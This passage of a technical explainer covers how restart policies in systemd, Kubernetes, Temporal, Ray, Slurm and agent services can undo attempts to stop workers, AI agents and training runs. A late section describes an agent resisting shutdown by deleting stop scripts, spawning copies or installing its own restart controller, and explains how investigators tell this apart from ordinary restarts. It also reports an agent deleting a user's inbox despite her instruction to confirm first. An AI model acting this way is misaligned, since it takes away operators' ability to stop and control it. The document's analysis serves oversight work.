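3. **End the worker.** Often the change does this by itself, as when someone scales a Deployment to zero. But suspending a CronJob leaves its current Jobs running, and `systemctl disable` leaves the service running.
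4. **Confirm that it has ended.** The evidence should come from the worker's machine or from the worker's effects, such as the log of the mail server, because a controller's record may show a deletion that never reached the machine.
5. **Watch for longer than the slowest controller's cycle.** A controller that the operator overlooked will usually reveal itself by starting the worker again.

For `mailer`, the steps look like this on a machine managed with Puppet and on a cluster managed with Flux:

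| Step | systemd and Puppet | Kubernetes and Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Find every controller | systemd, Puppet | kubelet, ReplicaSet, Deployment, Flux |
| Change the highest desired state | `ensure => stopped` in the catalog | `replicas: 0` in Git |
| End the worker | `systemctl stop mailer` | Flux applies the new number |
| Confirm | no `mailer` process on the machine | no `mailer` pod in the list, not even one marked "Terminating" |
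| Watch | more than 30 minutes | more than 10 minutes, if that is Flux's interval |

An operator watching duplicate invoices go out has good reason to swap the second and third steps, because `systemctl stop mailer` takes a few seconds and a change to the catalog may need a colleague's approval. The early stop lasts only until Puppet's next run, so the operator still has to change the catalog and then check again that `mailer` is down.

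The watching period also covers instructions that were already on their way. A controller can send a request based on the old desired state and then crash, and the request can arrive after someone has changed the desired state. Sun and colleagues proved that such requests eventually disappear and that the controller then corrects their effects. Similarly, a Puppet run that fetched its catalog just before the operator's change may start `mailer` once more, in which case only the next run stops it.

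If several controllers act independently, the operator needs to watch for longer than the longest cycle among them. If one passes its result to another, the operator needs to add their cycles together. For example, if a script copies manifests into a Git repository every hour and Flux reapplies them every ten minutes, the pods could return up to 70 minutes after the stop. The operator has to read the configuration to find triggers that are too rare to wait for, such as a monthly job or the next reboot. `systemctl list-timers --all` lists the timers on a machine, and `systemctl is-enabled mailer` shows whether the service will start at the next boot.

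## How do restart policies affect stopping AI agents and training runs?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls an AI model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as editing files or sending emails. It runs in ordinary processes and containers, so any of the controllers described so far can restart it. A restarted web server only has to accept new requests, but an agent may be six hours into a task when its process ends. Developers want a new process to continue from that point, so they store the agent's progress outside the original process. For the same reason, they save copies of a model during training. If an operator kills the process, the saved progress remains, and another process can resume from it.

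### Workflows that outlive their processes

Temporal is a system for running long tasks in this way, which its developers call durable execution. A developer writes the task as a program called a workflow. The steps that affect the outside world, such as calling an AI model or deleting an email, are called activities. Worker processes run the code, while a central service keeps a log of every step in a database. According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, the service recovers from a crash as follows:

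1. A worker dies partway through a piece of the workflow's code.
2. After a timeout, 10 seconds by default, the service logs the failure and schedules that piece again.
3. A worker fetches the log and runs the workflow's code from the beginning with the original input. Whenever the code reaches an activity that the log lists as complete, the worker uses the stored result instead of repeating the activity.
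4. Once the worker has passed the last logged event, it carries out new steps as usual.

The walkthrough describes a crash, but the service should respond to a `kill -9` in the same way. Killing every worker doesn't end the workflow either. Temporal marks a workflow as "Running" even when it is only waiting, and the workflow can continue as soon as somebody starts a suitable worker.

Suppose an agent is deleting 500 emails by mistake, with one activity for each email, and an operator kills the worker after 40 deletions. Another worker reads the 40 results from the log and continues with the next email. If the first worker died after deleting an email but before reporting it, the log has no result for that email, so the second worker may try to delete it again. Repeating a deletion is harmless, but a payment repeated this way could go out twice.

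Mistral AI's *Events* documentation describes the same kind of replay after a crash, restart or task reassignment.

To end the task, the operator has to act on the workflow. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two commands for this. Cancellation sends a request to the workflow's code, which can undo earlier steps before it finishes. An activity receives the request only when it sends a heartbeat, a regular progress report, so an activity without heartbeats runs until it finishes. Termination closes the workflow immediately, without cleanup, and works even if the code is stuck.

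However, terminating a workflow doesn't stop an activity that has already started. According to a reply in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server ends the workflow immediately but does not notify the workers. If a single activity deletes all 500 emails in a loop, the loop can keep running after the workflow's status has changed to "Terminated". The operator then has to kill the worker too, but this time another worker won't resume the work, because the workflow is no longer open.

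| What the operator does | Activity already under way | Rest of the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the worker | ends, but may run again on another worker | continues on another worker |
| Cancels the workflow | can end at its next heartbeat | runs its cleanup code, then closes |
| Terminates the workflow | may keep running | never runs |
| Terminates the workflow, then kills the worker | ends | never runs |

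The log records who requested the cancellation or termination and why, which is much more than systemd's `forbid_restart` records. Both commands close the workflow permanently, and Temporal has a separate pause command for workflows that someone wants to resume. But a schedule or another program can still start a new workflow from the same code, so the operator also has to look for those.

### Interrupting an agent session

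Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar design in a service that runs agents for customers. Each agent has a session, a log of everything that has happened. The harness is a program that calls the AI model, Claude, and passes Claude's requests to tools. Claude runs code in a sandbox, a separate container.

Anthropic originally kept all these parts in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost, so killing the container would also have ended the task. Anthropic then moved the session and the harness out of the container. Now, when a harness fails, a new one fetches the session's log and continues from the last event.

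The sandbox recovers differently because its restart depends partly on Claude. If the sandbox dies, the harness reports a tool error to Claude, and if Claude retries, the service can create a new sandbox. If an operator killed the sandbox to end a harmful script, Claude might treat the error as an ordinary fault and run the script again.

Customers can stop an agent by sending the session a `user.interrupt` event. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the interrupt immediately stops a response that the model is writing, but it can take longer to apply while a tool is running. The session then normally becomes idle with `end_turn` as the reason, the same as when the agent finishes its turn uninterrupted. A program can distinguish the two cases by reading further back in the log, which contains the interrupt.

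Interrupting an agent stops it only until it receives another message. If a customer's own program sends the agent a message every hour, the agent will be working again within the hour. To stop it permanently, the customer can delete the session or archive it, which keeps the log but blocks new events. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that neither command works on a running session, so the customer has to interrupt the agent first and wait until it is idle.

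An agent can also have open workflow runs, which are separate from Temporal's workflows. These runs can continue while the agent is idle, and an interrupt doesn't end them. Archiving a session with an open run may end the run or fail with an error. Before archiving, Anthropic recommends either waiting for the runs to end or sending the agent a message asking it to stop them, which works only if the model acts on the request.

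A spending limit produces a firmer stop. When a session reaches its budget, it pauses, and no message can resume it until someone changes or removes the budget. This is a latched stop, although the work resumes as soon as the limit is lifted, without the separate start that machinery requires. A spending limit is also of little use in an emergency, because a new limit has to be higher than the amount already spent, and a session created without a budget can't get one later.

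### Making the caller choose

Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, lets operators choose in the kill command whether an actor can restart. An actor is a worker process that keeps information in memory between calls. According to Ray's *kill* documentation, the command's `no_restart` argument is true by default, so `ray.kill(actor)` ends the actor permanently. Using `ray.kill(actor, no_restart=False)` allows Ray to start the actor again, which is useful when it hangs.

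The `max_restarts` setting limits how many times Ray restarts an actor. According to Ray's *Actor fault tolerance*, the default is 0, which means no restarts, and −1 means unlimited restarts.

| How the actor ends | `max_restarts=0` | `max_restarts=-1` |
|---|---|---|
| `ray.kill(actor)` | stays down | stays down |
| `ray.kill(actor, no_restart=False)` | stays down | restarts |
| `kill -9` on its process | stays down | restarts |
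| Its own code calls `os._exit(0)` | stays down | restarts |

The last row comes from an example in which an actor exits with code 0 after every ten tasks. systemd would count this as a clean exit, but Ray counts it as a failure and restarts the actor.

Like Ray, AWS lets an operator who removes one machine from a group choose whether it is replaced, but AWS requires the operator to state that choice each time. Ray's default saves typing and makes the stop permanent. If someone forgets the argument, the likely mistake is that a hung actor they meant to restart stays down.

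Killing the program that created an ordinary Ray actor also kills the actor, and Ray doesn't restart it, whatever the value of `max_restarts`. A detached actor keeps running after its creator dies. An example in Ray's documentation kills a creator with SIGKILL, after which its ordinary actor is gone but its detached actor still answers calls.

A restarted Ray actor begins with an empty memory unless its developer has saved its state. The sample actor `ImmortalActor` saves its data to a file and loads it whenever the actor starts. If the developer has turned on retries, Ray repeats calls that were under way when the actor died, so a call may run twice.

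### Restarting a training run

A large AI model trains on thousands of processors called GPUs. They exchange results continually, so a fault in one usually halts them all. The training program therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its progress, and restarts from the latest one after a fault. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each fault erases 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting takes additional time.

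*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, but that figure appears to include planned interruptions. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.78 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades or changes to the training data. Unexpected interruptions happened every 3.1 hours on average, and the roughly 78% of them that Meta linked to hardware happened about every four hours.

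Meta meant training to continue after even the 47 planned interruptions, so they were not deliberate stops in the sense used here. Stops that are meant to last are probably rare during a training run, and idle GPUs are expensive, so automatic restarts make sense. Meta reported needing significant manual work only three times in the 54 days.

ByteDance's ByteRobust detects and handles faults automatically. Some faults produce no error message, so an earlier ByteDance system, MegaScale, looked for them by monitoring for sharp drops in network traffic between GPUs, but a person still had to find the cause. If a controller relied on this evidence alone, an operator who froze a process to inspect it could trigger a needless restart, as with systemd's watchdog. ByteRobust also manages individual processes, whereas most such systems manage whole Kubernetes pods, so an operator who checks only a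 pod's owner in Kubernetes could miss a controller.

Smaller teams often use torchrun, the launch program of the machine-learning library PyTorch. It starts the training processes on a machine, usually one per GPU. If one fails, torchrun ends the others and restarts the whole group, up to the number of times set in `--max-restarts` (0 by default). Unlike systemd, torchrun counts a process that dies from SIGTERM as failed. An operator can end the whole group by sending SIGTERM to torchrun itself, which then stops its processes and exits.

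On shared clusters, a further controller often starts torchrun. Slurm, a widely used program of this kind, keeps a queue of jobs and starts each one when enough machines are free. It can put a job back in the queue after a machine fails, and it has separate commands for different intentions:

| Command | What happens to job 4312 |
|---|---|
| `scancel 4312` | ends and does not return to the queue |
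| `scontrol requeue 4312` | ends, returns to the queue and starts again when machines are free |
| `scontrol requeuehold 4312` | ends and returns to the queue, but can't start until someone runs `scontrol release 4312` |

The third command is a latched stop, and it suits an operator who wants to examine a run before deciding whether to continue it.

`scancel` ends one job, but a training run may consist of several. Many clusters limit how long a job may last, so teams submit a chain of jobs, each loading the previous one's checkpoint. If the next job has the option `--dependency=afterany:4312`, Slurm lets it start after job 4312 ends for any reason, including `scancel`. Training then resumes under a new job number. With `afterok`, the next job starts only if the previous one succeeded, but then a crash also prevents it from starting. An operator who wants to end the whole run should cancel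 the waiting jobs before the running one.

### Agents installed as background services

Some people run a personal agent, such as OpenClaw, on their own computer and give it access to their email and files. OpenClaw includes a background program called the Gateway, which it can install as a service under launchd on a Mac, systemd on Linux or Task Scheduler on Windows.

Sherman (2026), a Linux user, reports in *How to start/stop/enable/disable manually OpenClaw, Hermes, Signal?* that the agents OpenClaw and Hermes restarted within seconds whenever he killed them. The post is a conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini, which attributed the restarts to systemd. That explanation is plausible for Hermes, since Sherman later used `systemctl` to start a service named `hermes-gateway` without an error.

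Sherman's post doesn't establish what was restarting OpenClaw. Gemini suggested stopping `openclaw.service`, but systemd had no service with that name, although an OpenClaw process was running. Sherman had searched only system-wide services, and systemd also manages separate services for each user. According to OpenClaw's *Uninstall*, the Gateway on Linux is a user service, usually named `openclaw-gateway.service`. This would explain why the search found nothing, but the post doesn't confirm it.

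The personal blog post *How to Properly Close Clawdbot Daemon*, by kentchun33333, describes the same problem on a Mac. It explains that launchd immediately restarts Clawdbot, OpenClaw's earlier name, if someone kills it, and recommends unloading the service instead. Searching for "openclaw" can miss the service on a machine upgraded from a very old version, where it may still be named `clawdbot-gateway`.

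Deleting OpenClaw's command-line program doesn't necessarily stop the Gateway. The uninstall instructions include a procedure for people who find the service still running after they have removed the program. Without the `openclaw` command, they have to remove the service definition by hand.

On a Mac, the effect of OpenClaw's own stop command depends on an option. OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service* describes the differences:

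| What the user does on a Mac | How long the Gateway stays down |
|---|---|
| Kills the process | until launchd restarts it |
| `openclaw gateway stop` | at most until the next boot, when launchd can load it again |
| `openclaw gateway stop --disable` | until someone runs `openclaw gateway start` |
| `openclaw gateway uninstall` | until someone installs the service again |

The Mac app is another controller, because OpenClaw says that it automatically restarts a Gateway that has crashed.

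A user can also request a stop through a chat with the agent, in which case the Gateway has to stop itself. On Linux, systemd ends every process in a service's control group, including any stop command the service has started, so OpenClaw runs that command in a separate group. The chat reports only that a stop is scheduled. If systemd rejects the request after the Gateway has shut down its work, and the service is still active, the Gateway starts again within the same process. The user therefore has to check the service's status from outside to know that the stop worked.

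A chat message may not stop an agent at all. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, wrote that OpenClaw was deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she killed all the processes. The article doesn't report that the agent came back, so this is not a case of a restart policy undoing a stop, but it shows why a user may use `kill` first. If launchd had been set to restart the Gateway, the process would have returned, but it would have continued deleting emails only if OpenClaw resumed the interrupted task.

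### When a killed agent comes back

Under `Restart=always`, systemd restarts an agent's process after a kill, as it would any other program. This happens regardless of the model's aims, so even a model that obeys every instruction to stop will still return. An observer may mistake the restart for the agent resisting shutdown.

If the restarted process resumes from a log, the model continues from the last recorded event. Killing the old process adds no message to that log, so the model may have no sign that anyone objected to the task. In that case, its next action is weak evidence of how it would respond to a direct instruction to stop.

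A model acts against shutdown when its own actions help prevent or undo the stop, for example when it deletes a stop script or starts another copy of itself. An agent with permission to create services or scheduled jobs can also add its own controller to restart the process. An investigator therefore can't tell whether the model acted against shutdown just from the fact that a process came back, and has to find out what started it.

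On Linux, systemd logs its automatic restarts, and `systemctl show <service> --property=NRestarts` gives their number for one service. The investigator can then check who created the service and when. If a person installed it before the agent first ran, and the agent hasn't changed it since, the restart policy is enough to explain the agent's return. The investigator can also run a harmless program such as `sleep` under the same service settings and kill it. If that program also comes back, the return doesn't depend on the model.

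The hardest case is an agent whose ordinary duties include repairing faults. When Claude receives an error from a dead sandbox and asks for a new one, it is behaving as Anthropic intended, even if an operator killed the sandbox on purpose. To test whether a model would override a stop, the operator must first tell the model about the stop.

### Does the law require an AI system to stay stopped?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring or medical devices. The people overseeing such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

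Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how long a halt must last or what may end it. Read literally, it could allow a system that halts safely when someone presses the stop button and starts again at its next scheduled run. The EU's machinery regulation, by contrast, requires an emergency stop to stay engaged until someone releases it, and a separate action to restart the machine.

Two arguments favor a stricter reading. First, a system that restarts after 100 milliseconds has hardly come to a halt, and if its restart is dangerous, it was not in a safe state. Second, the same article requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and an automatic restart can override that decision. Both arguments support a stop that the restart policy cannot undo, but neither clearly requires a latch or a separate start.

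The article covers only high-risk systems, so it would not normally apply to a training run or to a personal agent that sorts email. For a system it does cover, the button should send its request to the controller, and the provider should test the button with the restart policy switched on.
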